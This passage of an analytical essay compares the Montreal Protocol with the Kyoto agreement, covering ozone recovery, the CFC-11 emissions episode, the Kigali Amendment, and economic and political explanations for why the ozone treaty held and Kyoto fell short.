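The world has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere is changing much more slowly because the gases last a long time and leak from old equipment. Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* gives figures from the 2022 edition of the scientific assessment that the treaty's science panel produces every four years. Chlorine had fallen by 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak, and bromine by 14.5 per cent from its 1999 peak.

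If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These forecasts come from the same 2022 assessment, as reported in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) article *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

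The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to the WMO (2026). The 2026 hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during the peak season, making it the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring (NOAA, 2026). Levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had hardly changed in a year, but an unusually strong polar vortex kept more air cold enough for ozone destruction. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000.

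Researchers also use computer models to simulate the "world avoided", in which nobody regulated CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (Newman et al., 2009) presents one such simulation, which assumed that production grew by 3 per cent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 per cent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. In the northern mid-latitudes, the summer radiation that causes sunburn more than doubled. A 2020 report from the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

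Such figures measure the treaty's effect only if governments would otherwise have done nothing, even as people went blind with cataracts and crops failed. That seems unlikely, since several had restricted CFCs in spray cans before anyone had observed damage. The models show convincingly that unlimited CFC use would have been disastrous, but they can't show how much of the reduction came from the treaty.

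### The effect on the climate

CFCs trap thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide, kilogram for kilogram, so phasing them out also slowed global warming. *The importance of the Montreal Protocol in protecting climate* (2007), by Guus Velders and colleagues, estimated that by 2010 the ozone treaty would be cutting emissions by the equivalent of about 11 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, five to six times Kyoto's first target of about 2 billion. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an advocacy group, still cites the study in *Montreal Protocol Is Successfully Tackling Climate Threat After Saving Ozone Layer* (2026).

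The ratio depends on how fast CFC use would have grown without controls, and it is large partly because Kyoto's target was small. But even a much lower estimate would still put the Montreal Protocol, a treaty about ozone, ahead of Kyoto on climate.

Later estimates measure the benefit in avoided warming. The International Institute for Sustainable Development says that the original measures will avert up to 1 °C of warming by 2050. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Paul Young and colleagues also accounted for the damage that extra ultraviolet light would have done to plants, which would then have absorbed less carbon dioxide. They found that without regulation of CFCs, the world would have been about 2.5 °C warmer by the end of the century. About 1.7 °C of this would have come from the heat that CFCs trap and 0.8 °C from the damage to plants. The second figure is less certain because nobody has tested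 how whole ecosystems respond to so much ultraviolet light.

### The return of CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, and the deadline for developing countries to phase it out passed in 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions of the gas had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or roughly 25 per cent, after 2012.

They inferred this from air samples taken at remote sites. The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere changes according to a simple balance:

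yearly change = emissions − amount destroyed

The stratosphere destroys about 2 per cent of the gas each year. If emissions are falling, the total should drop at a fairly steady pace, but after 2012 the drop slowed by about half. Shifts in air circulation could explain part of the slowdown, but the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. Other industrial gases in the samples from Hawaii suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

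The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using CFC-11 to make insulating foam, mainly because it was cheap. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues took measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan and ran weather models backwards to trace where air rich in CFC-11 had come from. They found that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before 2013, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. There were too few stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

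Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal production sites. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that global emissions had fallen from about 69,000 tonnes a year in 2014–2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, close to the level before the rise. The other parties never imposed sanctions on China.

The episode supports Harstad's point that a cheat can profit until others notice, though here the cheats were companies, not a government. Nobody published evidence of the rise for about six years, and governments' annual reports would never have revealed it. Once the evidence was public, the problem ended quickly, but some of the illegal gas is still inside the foam in buildings and will leak out over the coming decades.

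### Harmful substitutes and exempt uses

HFCs spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and their use grew by 10 to 15 per cent a year as countries gave up CFCs and HCFCs. The parties responded with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which requires countries to cut HFCs on three main timetables, as set out in the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). Each country's cuts are measured against its own baseline.

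| Countries | Controls begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat expected emissions without the amendment to grow from the equivalent of 1.45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050. It projects that the cuts will avoid 0.1 °C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5 °C by 2100. Most of that benefit depends on countries meeting targets that are still decades away.

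HFC-23, a waste product of making HCFC-22, is especially hard to track. It is among the most potent greenhouse gases the treaty covers, and measurements of the air imply emissions well above what countries report. In November 2026 the parties asked for more scientific analysis and encouraged one another to share data voluntarily.

Another gap, dating from the original treaty, is that companies may make unlimited amounts of a controlled chemical for use as feedstock, a raw material for other chemicals. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) write in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that negotiators exempted feedstock because they assumed only 0.5 per cent of it would escape. They argue that the resulting emissions are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Demand for feedstock keeps growing, partly because manufacturers use HCFC-22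 to make non-stick plastics. The Indian magazine Down To Earth, in *Repair delayed* (2026), reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay the recovery by up to a decade. The parties discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision.

The treaty has a similar loophole for methyl bromide, which countries may still use to kill pests in traded goods. Its concentration in the air has stopped falling. Nitrous oxide, which comes largely from farming, also destroys ozone, but the treaty doesn't control it. Lesotho proposed a scientific review of the gas in July 2026, but withdrew the proposal the same week after several countries objected that it could threaten agriculture and distract from existing commitments.

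### The treaty in 2026

All 198 parties to the Vienna Convention also belong to the Montreal Protocol. By October 2026, 175 of them, representing over 92 per cent of the world's population, had ratified the Kigali Amendment.

The United States is among them. Congress passed a law in 2020 that requires an 85 per cent cut in HFCs by 2036, and the Senate approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 votes to 27. In 2025 the Trump administration's EPA proposed to relax several deadlines for replacing HFCs in new equipment. But the United States still takes part in the treaty's meetings, where its recent complaints have mostly been about money. In July 2026 its delegates argued that the experts were costing "maximalist" scenarios for the Multilateral Fund.

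Experts revised their estimate of what developing countries would need for 2027–2029 to between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November, the parties settled on $695 million. Only $360 million of this is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier budgets. The previous three-year budget was a record $965 million, about half of it also carried over.

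Part of the earlier surplus came from delays during the COVID-19 pandemic, and developing countries now have to finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030 while also cutting HFCs. Donors can still cite the leftover money as evidence that the experts' estimates are too high. The Ozone Secretariat describes the new budget as adequate, although it is little more than half of the experts' lowest estimate.

At the same meeting, the parties tried to agree on adding air-monitoring stations in regions that have few, particularly in the Global South. They adopted no decision because they couldn't settle how the host countries would run the stations. A new illegal source of emissions in one of those regions would therefore be harder to trace than the one in eastern China.

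## Why did countries join the ozone treaty and keep to it?

Every country has now joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett gives much of the credit to the treaty's design, especially its trade restrictions. Other researchers think the countries that mattered most would have cut their CFCs anyway, because the benefits were enormous and the costs small. If they are right, applying the treaty's rules to a harder problem may achieve little.

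### What the United States stood to gain

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argued that American self-interest largely explains what happened to both treaties. He used 1988 estimates from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for Montreal and a 2000 book by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto. The table shows the benefits and costs to the United States alone, in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

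| | Montreal, with other countries | Montreal, US alone | Kyoto, with other countries | Kyoto, US alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The EPA expected that without controls, ozone loss would cause more than 5 million skin cancer deaths and 25 million cases of cataracts by 2165. Halving CFC use would reduce these to 200,000 deaths and 2 million cases. The agency also used a fairly low discount rate, the rate at which economists mark down future benefits. That choice matters a great deal when many of the deaths are more than a century away.

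Still, the EPA estimated that the benefits to the United States of acting alone were 65 times the costs, so the country would have gained even if the agency had exaggerated the benefits tenfold. On these figures, the United States was better off cutting ozone-depleting chemicals regardless of what other countries did. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a prisoner's dilemma and that "there was no incentive to defect".

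The Kyoto figures are harder to interpret. The $325 billion cost estimate assumes that rich countries could trade emission permits with one another. The cost would have been $852 billion without effective trading and $91 billion with worldwide trading, which is still more than seven times the $12 billion benefit. The benefit is small largely because Kyoto would have done so little. Nordhaus and Boyer put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, but they expected Kyoto to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100.

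Sunstein doesn't assume that senators consulted tables like this one before voting. The EPA's estimates came out after the United States had signed. But during the negotiations, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had also found that the benefits of preventing skin cancer deaths far outweighed the costs. This finding helped settle an argument between the EPA, which wanted strict controls, and the White House budget office, which did not. When a shorter version of Sunstein's article appeared in 2008, Daniel Magraw replied that cost-benefit analysis is not a reliable method. That is a fair objection to using the figures to guide policy, but they can still help explain what officials did.

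The timing is harder to square with Sunstein's argument. After banning most CFC sprays in 1978, the United States imposed no further major limits for almost a decade. The EPA proposed some in 1980, but the Reagan administration did not pursue them. One explanation for the delay is that the benefits of acting alone looked smaller at the time. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe 1997), a history of the chemical company DuPont's strategy on CFCs, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent in the early 1980s. This explanation is consistent with the argument from self-interest, but it means that governments' view of their interests depended heavily on the latest science.

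### Why other countries still mattered

American cuts would not have saved the ozone layer. Sunstein reports these projections of how much ozone the world would lose:

| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15.7% | 50% |
| The US alone keeps to the treaty's limits | 10.4% | 49% |
| Other countries join the treaty | 1.9% | 1.2% |

The United States could delay the damage by acting alone, but growing CFC use elsewhere would eventually offset almost all of its efforts. This also explains why it pressed other countries so hard to join. On the EPA's figures, their participation was worth about $2.2 trillion to the United States ($3,554 billion minus $1,352 billion), far more than the few hundred million dollars that rich countries first put into the Multilateral Fund.

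Other countries had less reason to act alone. Drawing on a 1997 Canadian study, Sunstein roughly estimates that from 1987 to 2060 the treaty would cost the world $235 billion and yield benefits of about $1.1 trillion, or nearly $5 for each dollar spent on cuts. A country that acted alone would pay the whole dollar but receive only its own share of the $5. If cuts cost about the same everywhere, it would need more than a fifth of the world's benefits to come out ahead, and few countries could expect that much. The first cuts were cheap and may have paid for themselves in many places, but for the average cut, most countries seem to have faced a prisoner's dilemma.

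In the negotiations, the United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95 per cent, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. They compromised on a 50 per cent cut. Britain had a large CFC export business and listened closely to its main producer, Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI). India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had produced over 90 per cent of the world's CFCs, and developing countries wanted looser limits and money before they would join. Sunstein accepts that some countries would have cut less, or not at all, without a treaty. His claim that there was no prisoner's dilemma holds for the United States and perhaps a few others, but not for the world as a whole.

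### Would countries have made the same cuts anyway?

In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) used data on many countries to test whether cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s matched Nash behaviour, in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others are doing.

Under the theory, contributions should rise with income in a straight line if countries have the same tastes. Because all countries share the same ozone layer, each should keep contributing until it has the same amount left to spend on other things, and a richer country must contribute more to reach that point. Murdoch and Sandler found a nearly linear relationship after allowing for differences in taste. Countries with more political and civil freedom cut more, and latitude may also have made a difference. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the cuts were consistent with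 countries acting independently.

The economist Ulrich Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, found a serious problem with the data. Many of the emission figures were estimates that the World Resources Institute, which compiled the data, had used to fill gaps. Wagner argued that the institute's method made richer countries appear to have cut more. The method also overstated the cuts compared with what governments had reported to the UN Environment Programme. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UN figures, the straight-line relationship disappeared.

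Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the Institute's figures were the right ones to use because policymakers at the time had responded to them. They added that the UN figures might be misleading because big producers probably stockpiled CFCs before switching to substitutes. The stockpiling argument is reasonable, but the first is less convincing. A government might rely on published estimates of what other countries were doing, but the test also requires data on how much each country actually cut.

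Even with perfect data, the test could not show whether countries cooperated. Rich countries used more CFCs, so if a treaty made every country cut by the same percentage, they would cut more tonnes, and the graph could look much the same as it would without cooperation. Some of the early cuts may also have been preparations for the treaty. Sunstein, who relies on Murdoch and Sandler's work, concedes in a footnote that it isn't clear how many of these cuts would have happened without the treaty.

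Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had made a real difference. Their result depends on a model of how emissions would have grown without cooperation, which nobody can observe. The statistical evidence on early cuts is therefore weak on both sides.

### The threat of trade bans

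Barrett agrees that the benefits were large but thinks the treaty was necessary to bring in countries that would otherwise have stayed out. In his account, the consumption limits and trade bans prevented leakage, and the bans also made staying out costly. The Multilateral Fund compensated poorer countries, which might have found membership a bad deal even with the bans.

DuPont warned that a phase-out needed to include as many countries as possible, or other manufacturers would relocate to countries that hadn't signed, a problem known as leakage.

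Governments rarely had to carry out the threat, and they did not suspend a member's trading rights until 2025. This fits Barrett's theory and the rival theory equally well. In Barrett's theory, no country is left to punish past the tipping point, but there would also have been none to punish if, as the rival theory holds, no country had wanted to stay out.

Barrett's account of a dispute over steel shows how a threat can work without being carried out. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and it kept them even after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a swing state in the coming presidential election. The European tariffs were due to begin in December 2003, but President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before then, so they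 never came into force. The timing makes it fairly clear that the threat worked.

China joined the ozone treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Both waited until the parties had created the Multilateral Fund, which suggests that money mattered. But both also joined before the ban on exports to countries outside the treaty began in 1993, so the dates alone can't show whether the fund, the ban or both persuaded them.

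In *Why Cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) built a statistical model in which one government's decision to ratify could depend on the decisions of others. They rejected free riding, or staying out to benefit from others' cuts, as a motive for not ratifying. This result doesn't decide between Sunstein and Barrett, because Sunstein could say that there was never much temptation to free ride, and Barrett could say that the trade bans had removed it.

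Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, studied when each country ratified to see how one country's decision to join affected the others. Under ordinary free riding, each new member makes joining less attractive to the rest, whereas an effective trade ban makes joining more attractive as membership grows. Eugenie Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, writes that Wagner's results suggest the trade measures encouraged full participation.

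This is probably the best statistical evidence for Barrett's view, though it is indirect. Governments may ratify at about the same time because they have all read the same scientific report or because substitutes have become cheaper. Wagner's model allows the benefits of membership to grow over time, but each country ratified only once, so it is hard to distinguish the influence of other members from the effect of news that reached everyone.

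Rich countries found it easy to comply with the treaty once companies were selling good substitutes, and poorer countries received money for the extra costs. But some companies still gained by ignoring the ban, even where the government might have had good reasons to want it. Some Chinese foam makers, for example, went back to using CFC-11.

### DuPont and the search for substitutes

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs. In the mid-1970s, DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It opposed regulation for over a decade, then changed its position in September 1986, a year before the treaty.

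DuPont's history complicates the popular explanation that it had already found substitutes and wanted governments to ban the competition. Maxwell and Briscoe write that its scientists had identified several replacements by the late 1970s, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. DuPont stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when new regulation looked unlikely. Richard Heckert, a senior executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". *Du Pont*, a hostile account by the campaign group Greenpeace, also says that the company suspended its research after Reagan took office, knowing that it faced no political pressure. The two accounts disagree about DuPont's motives but agree that it stopped the research.

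In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began reviewing the evidence. They found that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under almost every scenario they tested. The company decided that production should not grow. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

DuPont had commercial reasons to agree. Its main CFCs had not been very profitable since the 1970s, when the collapse of the American aerosol market left producers with too many factories. The new chemicals would be harder to make, so DuPont would face fewer competitors and could expect better margins. Its officials expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Customers would not pay that while they could still buy CFCs, so the company needed governments to create the market. A DuPont manager quoted in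 MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* said that firms in this industry "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

The CFC patents expired in the 1940s, according to Smith (1998) in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, which counts against some observers' suggestion that expiring patents explain DuPont's change of position. Smith also rules out a change of management. DuPont first supported only a freeze, and it preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted a phase-out within ten. In 1987 it told Congress that there was no "immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Opposing unilateral regulation was consistent with its commercial interests, since an American ban would have shrunk its existing business without creating a world market for the replacements.

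European producers suspected that the Americans had made a secret breakthrough. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 leading CFC substitutes. She compared the substitutes with other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the substitutes before 1987, and the number was not rising. After the treaty, patents rose by about 400 per cent and articles by about 500 per cent relative to the comparison group. Another statistical method gave increases of 135 and 180 per cent.

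Patents rose gradually after governments signed the treaty, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, which they would likely have rushed to patent right after the signing. Dugoua also argues that secrets would have been hard to keep in this industry and that a company that waited risked losing the patent to a rival.

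Her results don't prove that the treaty alone caused the research. The ozone hole had alarmed people two years earlier, and companies also expected American regulation. She checked whether consumer pressure could explain the rise and found that patents increased just as much for chemicals that consumers never encountered in their appliances. It is harder to separate the treaty's effect from that of the threat of domestic laws, partly because companies expected one to lead to the other.

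Whether substitutes came before regulation also depends on the product. CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, and Roger Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress began with uses that had readily available replacements. Companies could also use less CFC by recycling it or fixing leaks. Replacing CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners was much harder. Chemists had known about the most promising molecules for decades, but still had to find out whether they were safe, how to make them in bulk and how to adapt equipment to them. Most of that work came after 1987.

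Smaller companies as well as established producers saw an opportunity. Soon after the treaty, The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?* reported that Petroferm, a small Florida company working on a new solvent, was in the race to develop substitutes.

### The effect of the ozone hole

The discovery of the ozone hole is the best explanation for when governments acted. Negotiations on CFC limits had stalled in 1984. British scientists reported the hole in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. Neither the number of producers nor the cost of substitutes changed much in between.

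The ozone hole was also easy to understand. A 2026 blog post by Florian Jehn summarizes the sociologist Sheldon Ungar's argument that people could connect it with the protective shields in *Star Trek*. They could also respond to it, for example by staying out of the sun. The link to skin cancer had already made ozone loss seem personal. American consumers had cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half before the government banned CFCs in most sprays.

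Although the ozone hole had alarmed the public, scientists did not firmly attribute it to CFCs until March 1988, six months after the treaty was signed. Negotiators did have other evidence, especially a 1986 assessment by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), which found that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses. Assessments like this gave experts in different countries and organizations a common starting point. For example, Steed and McFarland's calculations at DuPont used models and assumptions similar to those in an earlier WMO report.

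Governments that had read the same scientific reports wanted very different treaties, so science can't explain the differences. In the mid-1980s, Europeans accused the Americans of "scare-mongering". By 1990, the European Community was calling for a complete phase-out of CFCs. The evidence against CFCs had become stronger by then, but the British chemical company ICI had also realized that it could make money from substitutes. It is hard to say which mattered more. The alarm seems to have put ozone at the top of the agenda, while national and commercial interests shaped what each government asked for.

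### Was ozone an easy problem?

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve", in reply to Tom Dlal's 2024 post celebrating the treaty's anniversary. The commenter's reason was that it involved a few factories in a concentrated industry that could easily switch to other chemicals. Jehn also calls it a relatively straightforward problem.

The case of methyl bromide, a pesticide, offers some support for this view. It came under the same treaty as CFCs, with the same meetings and much the same enforcement, but American farmers lobbied hard to keep it. According to Jehn, they won exemptions wherever a ban would cause "significant market disruption", which delayed the phase-out by several years. The disruption never came, and farmers were able to replace the pesticide fairly easily. The treaty's design was not enough to prevent the delay when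 an organized group expected to lose money.

If the ozone problem was easy to solve, we can learn little from the Montreal Protocol's success about problems in which no major country gains by acting alone or the companies that cause the harm have nothing else to sell. In such cases, negotiators could copy every clause of the protocol and still fail. Under Barrett's theory, a treaty may also have many members simply because its problem was easy to solve, which is another reason for caution.

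The ozone problem looks easier in hindsight than it did at the time. In 1975, a DuPont spokesman said that industries connected with CFCs contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people. European companies warned that restrictions would eliminate tens of thousands of jobs. In 1983, the economists Shapiro and Warhit estimated that holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500 to 1,000 per cent. According to Jehn, many economists doubted that countries could solve a problem of this kind.

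Dugoua argues that negotiators in 1987 expected the costs to be low, but that companies still had to do the research that made them low. The first target was modest because it reflected what industry thought it could achieve. Once the treaty was binding, companies had a reason to invest in substitutes. That investment made further cuts cheaper and allowed governments to agree on a complete phase-out. On this account, a treaty that requires only slightly more than countries would do alone can achieve a great deal, as long as it leads to better technology and governments keep tightening the rules.

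This is a good answer to the claim that substitutes were already available, but it is less persuasive against the other reasons for thinking ozone was easy. The United States already had a huge interest in stopping ozone loss, a few companies dominated production, and some of them could expect to profit from the change. The treaty did not create those advantages, and it could not guarantee that research would succeed. The negotiators were also fortunate that chemists already knew which molecules to try.

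## Why did the Kyoto and Paris agreements fall short?

The Kyoto Protocol gave rich countries legal limits on their greenhouse gas emissions but little reason to obey them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let every country choose its own target and included no penalties. Global emissions kept growing under both.

Governments had tried voluntary targets before Kyoto. A 1988 conference in Toronto called for a 20 per cent cut in the world's carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but by 2004 emissions were 32 per cent higher than in 1988. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each adopted the Toronto target, and Barrett reports that none met it. In the early 1990s, the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted the same tax. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, put the chances of that at nil.

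### Caps and permits

Kyoto capped the emissions of nearly 40 industrialised countries from 2008 to 2012. The caps averaged about 5 per cent below 1990 levels but varied widely between countries. The table compares some of them with emissions in 2005, leaving out forests and land use.

| | Kyoto cap, relative to 1990 | Emissions in 2005, relative to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| European Community (15 members) | −8% | −1.5% |
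| United States | −7% | +16.3% |
| Canada | −6% | +25.3% |
| Japan | −6% | +6.9% |
| Russia | 0 | −28.7% |
| Ukraine | 0 | −54.7% |
| Australia | +8% | +25.6% |

Kyoto set no emissions caps for China, India and other developing countries. Negotiators expected later agreements to lower the rich countries' caps step by step and eventually to cover everyone else.

A country could exceed its cap by buying permits from one that had emitted less than its own cap. The purpose was to make cuts where they were cheapest. For example, if cutting a tonne costs $50 in Japan and $10 in Poland, Japan can pay Poland $30 to make the cut, and each country is $20 better off.

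Trading permits only helps the climate if the seller has cut its emissions. Emissions in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours had fallen sharply when their industries collapsed in the early 1990s, and their caps were far above what they were likely to emit. Critics called the surplus permits "hot air". Suppose a rich country and a former Soviet republic each have a cap of 100. The republic emits 70, and the rich country wants to emit 120. If the rich country has to stay within its own cap, the two emit a total of 170. If it buys 20 of the republic's spare permits, they emit 190, and both comply with the treaty even though neither has cut its emissions.

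According to Barrett, Russia and the other former communist countries joined because they received these surplus emission allowances, known as "hot air". The surplus paid them to take part, much as the Multilateral Fund paid developing countries under the ozone treaty. But the fund paid for new equipment that didn't use CFCs, whereas buyers of hot air paid for emission cuts that a recession had already caused.

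Rich countries could also earn credits by paying for projects in developing countries, through the Clean Development Mechanism. Most of the early credits came from factories that destroyed HFC-23, the waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Barrett cites Michael Wara's calculation that destroying this gas would have cost less than €100 million, €4.6 billion less than buyers would pay for the credits. A factory could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling the refrigerant, so it had a reason to make more refrigerant and therefore more waste gas.

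### The American refusal

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that capped only industrialised countries' emissions or seriously harmed the American economy. Robert Byrd, who co-wrote it, feared "capital flight and a loss of jobs in the United States". President Clinton's negotiators agreed to such a treaty anyway, but Clinton never sent it to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds majority. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

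Some American opponents of Kyoto may have been looking for an excuse to reject it, but leakage was a real problem. If industry had moved to countries without emissions limits, the United States could have lost jobs for little benefit to the climate. The country also stood to lose heavily from Kyoto, according to the estimates Sunstein used.

The United States' refusal to ratify increased the bargaining power of the remaining countries. Kyoto could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36 per cent of those emissions, which left 64 per cent among the others. Japan and Canada together accounted for almost 12 per cent, and without them the rest would have reached only 52 per cent. This gave the two countries leverage when they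 demanded generous credit for their forests. Russia, with more than 17 per cent, could block the treaty by itself. It ratified in late 2004, and Kyoto took effect in February 2005.

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols could each take effect only after enough countries had ratified them. For Montreal, this rule may have helped countries reach the tipping point, where enough had joined that trade penalties gave the rest a reason to join too. Kyoto had no trade penalty and so no tipping point, and its rule let reluctant countries extract concessions that weakened the treaty.

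### A penalty that countries could bargain away

Negotiators left enforcement until after Kyoto and agreed on a system in 2001. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much in 2008–2012 would have to make up 130 tonnes in the next period. The extra 30 per cent was supposed to discourage countries from delaying their cuts.

But no country had a cap for the next period yet, and none could be given one without its consent. Suppose a country that is 100 tonnes over its cap expects a future cap of 1,000 tonnes, which the penalty would reduce to 870. The country can refuse to join the next agreement unless the others give it a cap of 1,130, which the penalty then brings back to 1,000. Barrett calls this a "phantom" penalty. The country could also leave, or it could accept the lower limit and miss it again, which would carry a larger excess into another period that nobody had negotiated.

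The penalty also was not legally binding when Barrett wrote in 2008. Article 18 of the protocol required the parties to adopt any binding penalty by amendment, and they had not done so. He argues that even a binding penalty would have failed, because the offending country would still have had to impose it on itself. In the steel dispute, by contrast, the European Union would have imposed tariffs on the United States.

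Kyoto allowed other countries to impose one punishment, suspending an offender's right to trade permits. But suspension would hurt some of the countries that had kept their promises. Suspending a large seller would reduce the supply of permits and raise their price, so buyers would object. Suspending a large buyer would lower the price, so sellers would object. Drawing on work by Steffen Kallbekken and Jon Hovi, Barrett concluded that members would probably be unwilling to punish an important trader.

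The treaty's enforcement committee suspended the trading rights of several countries, including Greece in 2008, Bulgaria in 2010 and Ukraine in 2011. All three had failed to keep proper records of their emissions, and they got their rights back after fixing the problem. So the threat of suspension could work against smaller traders that had an inexpensive way to comply. The committee never had to use it against a major economy that had missed its cap, which was the case Barrett had in mind.

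### Canada leaves

Canada came closest to testing the penalty. Its emissions in 2005 were about 30 per cent above its target, and the government that had ratified Kyoto predicted a gap of 45 per cent by 2010. The next government gave up on the target and announced in December 2011 that Canada would withdraw. The withdrawal took effect a year later, about two weeks before the five-year period ended. Peter Kent, the environment minister, said staying in would have meant spending about C$14 billion on permits.

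The other members did not punish Canada, and the treaty gave them no means of doing so. The case supports Barrett's view that a treaty can't enforce compliance if members are free to leave. It doesn't fit Harstad's explanation that compliance is hard because countries profit from cheating until others notice, because Canada had published its figures for years and everyone could see it was going to miss its target.

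Japan, Russia and New Zealand stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but refused emissions caps for a second period, from 2013 to 2020. The amendment that created that period entered into force on the period's last day, 31 December 2020. If any of the three countries had owed a penalty from the first period, there would have been no new cap to subtract it from.

### Did the remaining members keep their promises?

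*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (2016), by Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen, examined the final figures and found that, on paper, all 36 countries that took part to the end met their obligations. Twenty-seven of them stayed within their caps without needing anyone else's permits. The other nine (Austria, Denmark, Iceland, Japan, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Norway, Spain and Switzerland) emitted too much and made up the difference with permits or credits.

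Together, the 36 countries emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than they were allowed, but much of this surplus was hot air, and the 2008 financial crisis had reduced emissions in most of the other countries. With so many spare permits, the market price collapsed. By the end of 2012, a credit for a tonne of carbon dioxide cost less than one euro, which was too little to give anyone a reason to close a coal plant.

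Perfect compliance with Kyoto is weak evidence that it reduced emissions. The countries that would have found it hardest to comply had refused to join or had left, and most of the rest either had generous caps or could cheaply buy credits to cover their excess emissions.

### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

To measure Kyoto's effect, researchers have to estimate what members would have emitted without the treaty. In *The Kyoto Protocol* (2019), Nada Maamoun used a version of the synthetic control method, which compares each member with a weighted mix of countries without caps whose earlier emissions followed a similar path. If the member's emissions then fall below the mix's, the difference is the treaty's estimated effect. Maamoun found that members emitted about 7 per cent less than they would have without Kyoto, and called this a "hidden success".

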